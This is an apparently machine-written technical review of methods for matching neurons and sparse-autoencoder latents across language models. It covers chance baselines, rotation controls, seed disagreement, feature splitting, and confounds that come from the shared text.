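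Requiring a minimum number of firings removes the worst cases. Ognev and colleagues require ten, which lowers the chance level in the table to 0.1. But real activations vary in strength, and strong ones dominate the correlation. If two latents each fire ten times, once at strength 10 and nine times at strength 1, and only their strongest firings coincide, the correlation is 100/109, or 0.92. Checking how much of a high correlation comes from a single position would reveal such cases.

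Too little text can also hide a match. Ognev and colleagues classified each latent in their shared dictionary by which of the four models used it on at least 0.1% of tokens. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed to belong to only one model. On 100,000 tokens, 22% of these still seemed to belong to one model, 36% were shared, and 42% fell below the threshold in all four models.

### Tokens from the same document

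All these calculations assume that tokens are independent, which they are not. A sample of 30,000 positions might come from 60 documents of 500 tokens each. A unit that tracks the topic or language may barely change within a document, which leaves 60 independent observations instead of 30,000. With 32,768 candidates, this raises Zhang's limit from 0.03 to 0.55.

Sparse latents have the same problem. If one of the documents is about chess, a latent for chess might fire on all 500 tokens of that document and nowhere else. Another latent might respond to something unrelated that also occurs only in that document, such as its unusual formatting. The two would correlate at 1, and both would pass a minimum of ten firings. Requiring each latent to fire in a minimum number of documents would exclude them.

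Shuffling must also preserve this structure. Gröger and colleagues point out that clustered samples require restricted permutations, which preserve the dependence within each cluster. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the long runs of similar activations that make high correlations likely by chance, so the baseline is too low. A better method is to cut the text into chunks of equal length and shuffle whole chunks.

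A chunk shuffle also keeps each token at the same distance from the start of its chunk. Some neurons respond to a token's position in the context, whatever the text. Two such neurons still correlate after the shuffle, so the baseline includes correlation due to position, and only correlation due to content can exceed it.

The same applies to estimating how much a correlation would change with different text. A bootstrap randomly draws as many documents as the original sample contains, with replacement, and then recomputes the result. Suvorikova and colleagues recompute everything from the same draw, including each latent's energy, because the errors in these quantities are related.

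A correlation with a narrow bootstrap interval can still arise by chance. If two latents each fire once, on the same token, their correlation is 1 in every resample that includes that token's document and undefined in the others, so the interval would run from 1 to 1.

### Choosing partners on one text and scoring them on another

A high correlation that arises by chance is unlikely to recur on new text, so researchers can find each unit's best match on one set of documents and compute that pair's correlation on another. An unrelated pair then has an expected correlation of zero, however many candidates there were.

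de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used this method to compare 12 language models on 627 sentences. With so few sentences, the choice of partner could inflate the scores considerably. For 768 candidates, the width of the smallest models in the study, Zhang's limit is 0.15. The average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27, and none of that comes from picking the luckiest candidate.

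The data should be split by document, since two sentences from the same passage share a topic. De Varda and colleagues held out whole passages for this reason in a similar comparison with human brain recordings.

Holding out text is harder for rare latents. A latent that fires ten times will have about five firings in each half of the text, and may have none in the half used for scoring, which leaves its correlation undefined. Held-out text removes only the inflation that comes from choosing the match. Two units that both respond to commas will still correlate on new text, whether or not the match is interesting.

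### What each baseline destroys

A baseline is the score that the same procedure gives after somebody has deliberately destroyed the correspondence under test. Researchers use several, and they answer different questions:

| Baseline | Destroys | Leaves intact | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled positions, then a new search | The link between the two models' inputs | Each model's activations and the search for a maximum | Are the two models' activations related at all? |
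| Random pairing | The choice of partner | The shared text | Is the pair closer than two arbitrary units? |
| Permutation within frequency bands | The choice of partner | The shared text and, roughly, how often the partner fires | Is the pair closer than two equally common latents? |
| Random rotation of a layer, then a new search | The individual axes | The layer's information and the shared text | Are the axes special? |
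| Raw dimensions, then a new search | The contribution of the SAE | Both models and the shared text | Does the SAE improve on the model's own coordinates? |

Another control uses untrained networks. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found one case in which untrained image classifiers matched each other better than trained ones did.

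#### Shuffling the order of the latents

A baseline can also fail to destroy anything. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose to compare models trained on different languages by running them on translations of the same sentences and matching their latents one to one. One of their proposed baselines shuffles the order of one model's latents before the matching. This cannot change the score. If a latent's correlations with three candidates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, reordering the candidates might give 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, but the highest is still 0.9. For any permutation $\pi$,

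$$\max_j r_{i,\pi(j)} = \max_j r_{ij}$$

The same is true of one-to-one assignment, because the algorithm finds the best arrangement whatever order it starts from.

Zhou and Salhan also propose matching a model to a copy of itself with the latents in a different order. This gives a perfect score, so it is a check on the code rather than a baseline. Their remaining proposal, shuffling the sentences of one model, is a sound baseline if the matching is done after the shuffle.

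#### Fixed pairs and best matches

Shuffling the latents after the matching does have an effect, since it gives each latent a random partner, but the correlation with a random partner is not a fair baseline for a best match. In the three-by-three table of correlations in the previous section, the best matches for X1, X2 and X3 average 0.8, while all nine entries average 0.43. This gap alone does not show real correspondence. A table of pure noise would have a gap too, because the highest number in a row is above the row's average unless all the numbers in the row are equal.

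Random pairing is a fair baseline only for pairs chosen without looking at their correlations on the evaluation text. These include pairs chosen on separate text and latents in a shared dictionary, which are paired by index.

Even for fixed pairs, it helps to choose random partners that fire about as often as the latent they are paired with. Two latents cannot fire together more often than the rarer one fires, so their correlation is at most about $\sqrt{n/m}$, where $n$ is the smaller firing count and $m$ the larger. For example, a latent with 10 firings cannot correlate much above 0.1 with one that has 1,000. Random partners with very different frequencies would make the baseline too low.

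When the best match is chosen and scored on the same text, the direct way to measure chance is to shuffle documents or chunks, recompute the whole correlation table and search it again with the same filters. This takes a lot of computation, but a few shuffles should be enough for a summary figure such as the median, which averages out chance variation across thousands of latents. Because chance levels depend strongly on firing counts, the comparison should be between latents that fire about equally often.

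### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a rotation baseline to find out how many neurons recur when a model is trained again. They compared five GPT2-medium models that differed only in random seed, using 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They excluded padding, newlines and start-of-text markers.

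For each MLP neuron in the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron, at any layer, in each of the other four models. They then multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and searched again. A random Gaussian matrix is only approximately a rotation, but each mixture is still a random direction in the layer, which is what the comparison requires.

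The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \Big( \max_{j \in N(m)} r_{ij} \; - \max_{j \in N_R(m)} \bar r_{ij} \Big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of the other four models, $N(m)$ is the set of neurons in model $m$, and $N_R(m)$ is the set of its random mixtures. Neuron $i$ has correlation $r_{ij}$ with neuron $j$ and $\bar r_{ij}$ with mixture $j$. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6. Both terms are maxima over the same number of candidates, so the baseline properly repeats the search.

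Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but much higher in GPT2-small (4.16%). The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but they did not settle the question. Size cannot fully explain these differences, because GPT2-small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons.

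The neurons that qualified were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single word, others to grammatical forms, to places in a particular region or to medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded most to the letter itself and then to tokens beginning with it. The results were also fairly consistent across seeds. For the average neuron, the correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar of the other models than in the least similar.

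The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists. In a follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five seeds of GPT2-small three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens. They counted 11.33% of neurons as universal with a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% with 0.5 and 2.41% with 0.6. A figure such as "1 to 5% of neurons are universal" therefore depends mostly on the threshold chosen.

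#### What a rotation tests

Suppose a neuron has a perfect counterpart in a layer of 4,096 neurons that all vary independently and by equal amounts. A random rotation replaces the layer's neurons with mixtures of them, each containing a small part of the counterpart. A typical mixture correlates with the neuron at about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, and the best one at about $\sqrt{2 \ln 4096 / 4096}$, or 0.06. This is the chance formula with the number of neurons in place of the number of positions. The excess correlation would be 1 − 0.06, or 0.94.

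If most neurons in the layer follow one common signal, such as whether the text is code, many random mixtures of neurons will follow it too. The rotation then barely lowers the best match, so the excess correlation is close to zero even if the original match was high.

A rotation baseline therefore tests whether individual neurons match better than random directions in the same layer. It does not measure the correlation expected by chance. With 100 million independent tokens and 98,304 normally distributed candidates, the highest chance correlation would be only 0.0005. A baseline well above that reflects information the two models share, so subtracting it removes some of their agreement.

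For the same reason, a low excess correlation does not mean that two models have little in common, since one may be a rotated version of the other. A high excess correlation also does not show that neurons are the best choice of directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are mostly inactive, with occasional strong activations. Random mixtures of thousands of neurons rarely have this pattern, but SAE latents do, and the baseline does not include them.

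de Varda and colleagues measured how much of a typical match depends on the axes. They rotated the hidden states of their models gradually, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) had done for image networks, and repeated the matching at each step. When they compared Pythia-160M with the other models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop was consistent, occurring in all 12 pairs, but more than nine tenths of the correlation survived. They also searched for the rotation that would align the models best, and the original axes fell well short of it. They call the axes "partially canonical".

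This result is compatible with the universal neurons in GPT-2. Rotation can barely change the average over all axes while strongly affecting a small minority of neurons. The GPT-2 study also looked at MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, while this one looked at the hidden states passed between layers, where there is less reason to expect one.

### Floors for sparse autoencoders

A natural comparison for SAE latents is with the raw dimensions of the residual stream, which the SAE takes as input. Ognev and colleagues matched these dimensions across their four models, using 300,000 positions. The median best match was 0.14 if they ignored the sign of the correlation and 0.13 if they didn't. Excluding dimensions with extremely large activations made no difference.

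This floor of 0.14 is about 20 times the 0.007 expected from sampling noise with 2,048 candidates and 300,000 independent positions. Tokens from the same document are not independent, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Raw dimensions correlate across models mainly because each one carries traces of many features that both models represent. A median of 0.14 between SAE latents would mean that the SAEs had added nothing. Ognev and colleagues found a median of 0.45 for separately trained SAEs of different models, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs of the same model.

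The floor applies to the median and is not a threshold for individual latents. Raw dimensions are active on every token, so their chance level is low and uniform, but a latent that fires only ten times could reach a correlation of 0.14 with two coincidences, or with one if its activations are uneven.

Ognev and colleagues also tested their shared dictionary by permutation. They divided each model's latents into ten bands by how often the model used them, then shuffled the latents within each band and recomputed the results 100 times. The correlation between the shuffled pairs was about 0. All the real scores were higher than in any of the 100 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles.

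This is the right test for the fixed pairs of a shared dictionary. It does not give the chance baseline for the 0.45 from separately trained SAEs, where each latent had thousands of potential partners. Comparing that figure with zero would overstate the match.

The same shuffles show why a baseline is useful even when a score is high. The effective number of models that use a latent is 4 when all four use it equally often. The real figure was 3.88, but the shuffled dictionaries scored 3.65, because shuffling within frequency bands gives each latent random partners that are about as common as it is. Frequency also explains why the models' selections overlapped by about 3 latents out of 128 per position after shuffling. If all 32,768 latents fired equally often, two unrelated selections of 128 would share only 0.5 on average.

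## How many features find a partner in another model, and which are missed?

In two small models trained on the same text, more than half of one model's SAE latents have a partner in the other with a correlation above 0.7. In four larger models from different developers, only about a third have a partner with a correlation above 0.5. Models could share many more features than these matches suggest, because even two SAEs trained on the same model don't match completely.

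### Pythia and Mamba

The higher figure comes from Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, two models of similar size trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They used SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer, of the older design that penalises the total size of the activations. For each of the 294,912 Pythia latents, they found the highest correlation with any of Mamba's 589,824 latents over one million tokens.

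They then repeated the search with three other sets of candidates:

| Candidates for the Pythia latents | Mean best match |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.2 |

The random SAEs had as many latents as the Mamba SAEs and were equally sparse. Like the rotation baseline for neurons, they test whether the trained latents match better than arbitrary directions, but they don't measure how high a correlation could arise from sampling noise. Wang and colleagues drew 16 sets of random SAEs and estimated that the mean would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

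The other rows separate the possible reasons for an imperfect match. Retraining only the SAEs lowers the mean from 1 to 0.806. Retraining the language model as well lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by a further 0.044. Retraining the SAEs therefore accounts for about 60% of the total shortfall, and the change in architecture, which the study was designed to test, accounts for about 14%.

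The correlations vary widely around the mean. Over 55% of Pythia latents had a best match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. Wang and colleagues also tried RWKV, another architecture without attention, and obtained slightly lower correlations.

These figures come from the published version of the study, which used SlimPajama, a large text collection. The preprint used OpenWebText and reported means of 0.81 for the second set of SAEs, 0.76 for the second Pythia model and 0.74 for Mamba. The mean for the second set of SAEs is nearly the same in both versions, but the mean for Mamba differs by 0.06, more than the apparent effect of architecture in the published version. Differences of a few hundredths between studies are probably not worth interpreting.

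#### Simple latents match best

Latents with correlations close to 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a word, suffix, digit or punctuation mark. For more complex latents, the best match usually has a correlation between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two latents can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples, which lowers their correlation.

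To check this on more latents than they could read themselves, they gave GPT-4o the ten passages that activated each latent most. GPT-4o rated each latent's complexity from 1, for a single token such as an opening bracket, to 5, for varied contexts with a common theme. Simpler latents tended to match better, both in Mamba and in the second Pythia model. The trend was weaker between two sets of SAEs on the same model, which suggests that complex features differ more between models and that the SAEs alone do not cause the low correlations. Correlation also fell from the early layers to the late ones, where features tend to be more complex, which is consistent with this trend.

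Most latents with a best match below 0.2 had no discernible pattern. A random SAE would match them about as well, so many may be artefacts of training rather than features that Mamba lacks.

Four pairs from Wang and colleagues illustrate intermediate correlations. Two latents for the phrase "more or less" correlate at 0.83, and two for the word "in" at 0.68. In the third pair, which correlates at 0.36, one latent responds to kinds of intellectual works and the other to long words connected with books, videos and events. In the fourth, at 0.30, one responds to "was" along with a neighbouring word, and the other to the concept of being. The latents in each of the last two pairs are related, but a label written for one would be misleading for the other.

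#### Subtracting the effect of complexity

Complex latents match less well even when only the seed differs, so Wang and colleagues also took each latent's highest correlation with a Mamba latent and subtracted its highest correlation with a latent in the second Pythia model. The difference was within 0.05 of zero for more than 60% of latents and between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%. They conclude that most features appear in both architectures.

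The subtraction shows that architecture has little additional effect on most latents, but not that those latents have counterparts, because a latent with a best match of 0.15 in both models has a difference of zero, just like one with a best match of 0.95 in both. Counting only latents that match well in the second Pythia model would give a better estimate of how many survive the change in architecture.

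Wang and colleagues also point out that SAEs recover only some of a model's features. The rarer features that SAEs miss could differ more between architectures, and matching latents would not reveal this difference.

### Four models from different developers

Ognev and colleagues made a harder comparison, between Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models have different tokenizers and training data, and Gemma also differs from the others in width. For each model they trained a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, 128 of them active at a time. They then looked for each latent's best match in each of the other models, using 100,000 positions of text not used to train the SAEs.

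The median correlation was 0.45 overall and ranged from 0.40 to 0.51 across the six pairs of models. In a second calculation on 300,000 positions, the median was 0.43 and 35% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. Of the 50 positions that activated a matched latent most strongly, a median of 15 were also among its partner's top 50, whereas unrelated latents would share none.

#### The same-model ceiling

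The median of 0.45 is better judged against 0.77 than against 1, because 0.77 is all that two SAEs reached when Ognev and colleagues trained them on Qwen3-1.7B from different seeds. Both SAEs read the same activations, so every feature available to one was available to the other, and their explained variance matched to within 0.001. The shortfall from 1 must therefore come from the SAEs.

A comparison between two models has the same source of disagreement, plus any real differences between the models. So 0.77 is a reasonable ceiling for the median between models, and 0.45 should be compared with that. The ceiling applies only to the median. In the Pythia study, some individual latents had a better match in Mamba than in the second Pythia model.

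The ceiling must be computed with the same matching rule as the score. For a study of mutual best matches, the ceiling would be the 0.87 found for such matches between the two Qwen3 SAEs, whereas the 0.45 covers all best matches.

Psychologists have a standard correction for a similar problem, in which two unreliable tests correlate less than the abilities they measure. If SAE training acts like independent noise, then

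$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{models}} \sqrt{c_A\, c_B}$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the correlations between two SAEs of model A and between two SAEs of model B. Both are 0.77, so the corrected correlation is 0.45/0.77, or 0.58. The same calculation for Pythia and Mamba gives 0.681/0.806, or 0.84.

These figures are rough guides at best. The calculation treats disagreement between SAEs as simple noise, which it is not, and uses averages that may cover different sets of latents. The ceiling of 0.77 also comes from a single pair of seeds in one of the four models. If the SAEs of another model agreed with each other at only 0.6, the corrected figure for that model and Qwen3 would be 0.66 instead of 0.58.

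#### Why the two studies differ

The gap between the studies is larger than Wang and colleagues' mean of 0.681 suggests, because over 55% of their latents exceed 0.7, so their median must also be above 0.7. SAE training is unlikely to explain the gap, because the two ceilings are similar, at 0.81 and 0.77.

Several other differences between the studies also favor more matches between Pythia and Mamba. These two models share a tokenizer and training data, which the four larger models do not. The Pythia study averages over all layers, including the early ones where simple latents match well, and lets a partner come from any layer, whereas Ognev and colleagues used one late layer per model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is too early to conclude that larger models have less in common.

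### Why SAEs of the same model disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, only 30% of features also appeared in a second SAE. For an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, the share was 42%.

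Paulo and Belrose got these percentages by comparing the SAEs' weights, not by correlating activations. They could compare weights directly because both SAEs belong to the same model and so share a space. They found the optimal one-to-one assignment between the encoder vectors, and another between the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared only if both assignments pair the same two latents, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

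The test is strict enough that many pairs that fail it are still much closer than chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. The choice of assignment matters less, since using the nearest latent instead of a one-to-one partner left the share almost unchanged.

A share based on weights also can't be converted into one based on activations. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents with identical directions can never fire together, while two with perpendicular directions can always fire together in exact proportion. The 30% figure therefore helps explain why the same-model ceiling is below 1, but we can't use it to predict the ceiling.

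#### Which SAEs agree more

Agreement depends strongly on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs that penalise total activation than for TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents shared in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older activation-penalty design.

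Training time may have affected the ceiling of 0.77. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, while Ognev and colleagues used 3.9 million positions and went over them up to 64 times. More varied data might have made Ognev and colleagues' SAEs agree better, both within a model and between models.

Training more SAEs recovers some of the missing latents, but slowly. For Pythia-160M, 58% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart when there was only one other SAE, and about 35% still had none when there were eight others. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this trend better than one that falls to zero.

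#### Are the unmatched latents real?

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched latents were all noise, in which case a low rate of matching would not matter much. They had a language model write a label for each latent and then use the label to predict which passages activate it. Labels were better on average for latents that recurred in more SAEs, but many labels for latents that appeared in only one SAE also predicted activations well.

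For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted activation with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its assigned partner in the second SAE responded to short strings inside longer words, and the two latents had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher with only the second SAE might have concluded that the model did not represent such citations separately. That conclusion would have been wrong, because both SAEs were trained on the same model. The same mistake is possible when the SAEs come from different models, where it is much harder to detect.

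A larger experiment suggests that unstable latents matter less than one would expect from how many there are. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% of them did. Most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

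The average is much higher than the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. They used larger dictionaries, different models and a stricter definition that includes the encoder.

The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still worsened the reconstruction far less than removing the stable ones. It also worsened the model's predictions far less when the reconstruction replaced the model's real activations.

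Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar imbalance in three small language models. The strongest latents, together holding half of an SAE's activation energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the measured disagreement between seeds. The weakest, holding a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. Counting latents weights them all equally, so it makes two SAEs look more different than a measure weighted by activation would.

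It is less clear which kinds of features are unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels that Gerasimov and colleagues generated for unstable latents, but in only 11.3% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the labels for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. In the Pythia study, by contrast, prefixes, suffixes and punctuation were among the best-matched features. Frequency may partly explain the difference, since a latent for a common suffix is easier to learn than one for a rare fragment. The studies also used different kinds of SAE, layers and similarity measures.

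#### The same subspace with different axes

Gerasimov and colleagues also looked at the unstable latents as a group. Although their individual directions rarely recurred across SAEs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every SAE, and this part had fewer dimensions than the part covered by the stable latents. The unstable latents therefore seem to capture shared structure that each SAE splits into different directions.

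Suppose two SAEs each describe the same plane with two perpendicular latents, and one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other. Each latent's best cosine with a latent in the other SAE is then 0.71, which only just passes the usual threshold. In four dimensions, the best cosine can be as low as 0.5 for every latent. Matching latents one by one would then find no shared features, even though the two sets of latents can express exactly the same activations.

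### Features divided differently

SAEs can also divide the same feature into different numbers of latents, which is called splitting. One SAE might have a single latent for country names, while another has separate latents for countries in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas.

Suvorikova and colleagues work out how much this lowers the match. Let the single latent have activation $z$. Part $i$ has the same activation on its own share of the text, $A_i$, and is silent elsewhere, so its activation is $z\,\mathbf{1}_{A_i}$, where $\mathbf{1}_{A_i}$ is 1 on $A_i$ and 0 outside it. Write $m$ for the energy of the whole latent, $\mathbb{E}[z^2]$, and $m_i$ for the energy of the part, $\mathbb{E}[z^2 \mathbf{1}_{A_i}]$. The average product of the two activations is also $m_i$, because the part is either equal to the whole or zero. Their uncentred cosine is therefore

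$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

For an even split, this gives:

| Number of parts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of each part to the whole | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

For rare latents, the Pearson correlation is almost the same. It is 0.499 when a latent fires on 400 of 100,000 tokens and one of its parts fires on 100 of those 400. The activations of all the parts add up to $z$, so their sum matches it perfectly.

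An even split into five would thus produce the median of 0.45 that Ognev and colleagues found, even if the models had exactly the same features. There is no evidence that this happened, but it can't be ruled out from the median alone.

A correlation of 0.5 does not imply splitting either. Two latents that each fire 400 times, 200 of them together, also correlate at about 0.5. In a split, the more common latent is active every time the rarer one fires, whereas in this example each latent is active only half the time the other fires. Measuring how often the other latent is active when the rarer one fires, for each moderately correlated pair, would identify many split features with little extra computation.

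Two latents from TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, come close to this pattern. Both respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The optimal transport plan of Suvorikova and colleagues assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of what the second received. On this measure, the first latent corresponds to roughly half of the second.

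Splitting affects the matching rules differently. Under best match, all four continent latents in the example match the country latent, each with a correlation of 0.5. Under mutual best match, at most one of them can match it. One-to-one assignment also pairs only one of them with the country latent, and it pairs the other three with whatever latents remain.

#### Dictionaries of different widths

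A larger dictionary tends to contain narrower latents, so comparing SAEs of different widths makes splitting more likely. Suppose one SAE has 8,192 latents, the other has 32,768, and every latent in the smaller one splits evenly into four. The median best-match correlation is then 0.5 in both directions, which could easily be mistaken for a real difference between the models. Training both SAEs at the same width avoids this problem. But models with different numbers of features may still divide them differently at equal widths, and even two seeds of the same model agree less as the SAEs get wider.

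#### Absorption

In absorption, a latent for a general feature does not fire on some inputs because a more specific latent represents that feature instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with L might fire on "lion" in one SAE but not in another, where the "lion" latent also represents the initial letter.

If absorption removes a share $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy, the remainder is one part of a split and has similarity $\sqrt{1 - \varphi}$ to the original. Suppose the latent for L fires equally strongly on 1,000 tokens, 50 of which are "lion". Losing those 50 lowers the similarity only to 0.97. The latent would have to lose 51% of its energy for the similarity to fall to 0.7, and 75% for it to fall to 0.5.

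Mild absorption therefore rarely hides a match. The greater risk is overlooking a systematic exception because the correlation is high. If a researcher transferred the label "begins with L" to the second latent, the label would be right for almost every word but wrong for "lion".

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason SAEs of the same model disagree, because absorption increases with longer training while disagreement decreases. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was not designed for MLPs.

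### Partners at another layer or position

A latent may also go unmatched because its partner is in a layer nobody searched. Even between Pythia and Mamba, partners are not always at the same relative depth. Wang and colleagues found that Pythia's first two layers corresponded to Mamba's first five, and Pythia's first three to Mamba's first seven. Mamba has twice as many layers, so at equal relative depth the numbers would be four and six. Ognev and colleagues compared only one layer per model, so the number of partners they missed this way is unknown.

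Two matching latents can also have a correlation close to zero if the feature lasts only one token and one latent always fires a token later than the other. Wang and colleagues found this kind of delay inside Mamba, which often writes information about a token into its running state at the next position. They did not test whether the delay also affects SAE latents. Shifting one model's activations by a token and repeating the search would be an easy way to check.

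### Superposition arranged differently

Comparing neurons instead of latents avoids the variability of SAEs. But if neurons respond to mixtures of features, two models can represent the same features and mix them differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how this affects matching.

A neuron that mixes $n$ independent features in equal parts has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with a neuron for just one of them, as with the rotated units for French and code. For three features, that is 0.58, the same as for a feature split evenly into three latents. The correlation can be lower if both neurons are mixtures. For example, a neuron that mixes features 1 and 2 equally has a correlation of 0.5 with one that mixes features 2 and 3 equally.

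To see whether such differences arise in training, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks, identical except for their random seed, to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Because the features were artificial, the researchers could read from the weights which neurons represented which features. Even for features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5.

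They then fitted an SAE to each network and matched the latents instead, using a form of optimal transport that gives all units equal mass. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features, so a perfect method would have scored close to 1. The SAEs approached that score without reaching it. With 8 neurons the score fell, possibly because the two networks had fewer features in common.

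Results for real image classifiers were mixed. In a vision transformer, SAE latents matched better across seeds than neurons did at both layers tested. In ResNet50, the latents matched better than neurons in a late layer but worse in a middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest that the middle layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, so the SAEs may have created some of the agreement.

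Longon and colleagues did not test language models. The nearest equivalent is Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba. Pythia's neurons had a mean correlation of 0.29 with their best matches among similar units in Mamba, compared with 0.68 for SAE latents. Such a gap would appear if the two models arranged superposition differently. But Mamba has no MLP neurons, and the units used in their place have a different function, which could lower the correlation even without superposition.

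## When does a match reflect the text or the autoencoder and not the models?

A high correlation that is not due to chance can still come from the text or the SAEs. Both models read the same text, so two units that each follow some property of that text will correlate, whether or not they represent the same feature. The SAEs can also create agreement or hide disagreement. Longer samples, held-out documents and shuffled baselines do not remove these matches, because the correlation is real and will recur on similar text.

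### Units that follow the text

The simplest case is a pair of latents that follow a single word. Suppose a latent in each model fires whenever "bank" appears and nowhere else, but how strongly it fires depends on something different in each model. If the activations at those positions have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in both models, and the word is rare, the correlation is about

$$r \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$$

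When $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, the correlation is 0.8. The pair would pass most thresholds because of the word alone, even with no agreement about its context.

Two latents that activate on the same word can correlate strongly even if they respond to its context in opposite ways. Suppose "bank" occurs 100 times in 100,000 tokens, and half of those occurrences refer to riverbanks. The latent in model X has activation 3 for riverbanks and 2 for financial banks, while the latent in model Y has activation 2 for riverbanks and 3 for financial banks. If both are zero on all other tokens, their correlation is 0.92.

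Punctuation produces many matches that reflect the text because it is so common. A match between two latents that activate on commas is correct, but it shows little about what the models have learned, since the comma is already in the input. The same is true of matches between units whose activation depends on a token's position in its chunk.

Topics are harder to spot. Suppose model X has a latent that is on throughout passages about Paris, and model Y has one that is on throughout passages about France. Here are their correlations on two imaginary collections of 1,000 passages of equal length:

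| Corpus | About Paris | About the rest of France | About other places | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel articles | 90 | 10 | 900 | 0.94 |
| News reports | 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.30 |

On the travel articles, this pair would pass every test for chance. Ninety separate passages support the correlation, new travel articles would give about the same figure, and shuffling the passages would bring it close to zero. The correlation is also higher than the median of 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found between two SAEs of the same model. A researcher who copied the label "Paris" to model Y would have no sign that it was wrong until the latent fired on a report about farmers in Brittany.

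This mistake can happen even if model Y has its own Paris latent. SAE training is noisy, so the two models' Paris latents might correlate at only 0.9, and the best-match rule would choose the France latent instead.

A strong correlation between two latents of the same model is one warning sign. If model X also has a France latent, it too will correlate at 0.94 with its Paris latent on travel articles. The text does not separate the two latents, so a match to either is ambiguous.

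### Matches that need no training

Even an untrained network can have units that follow tokens. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to several untrained versions of them. In some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the token embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. Another version was the model before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each embedding, so a token had a different vector every time it occurred.

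They then had a language model label each of 100 latents from each SAE, and measured how well the labels predicted where the latents fired. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and untrained networks scored about the same, while the noise control scored near chance. The trained model had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes.

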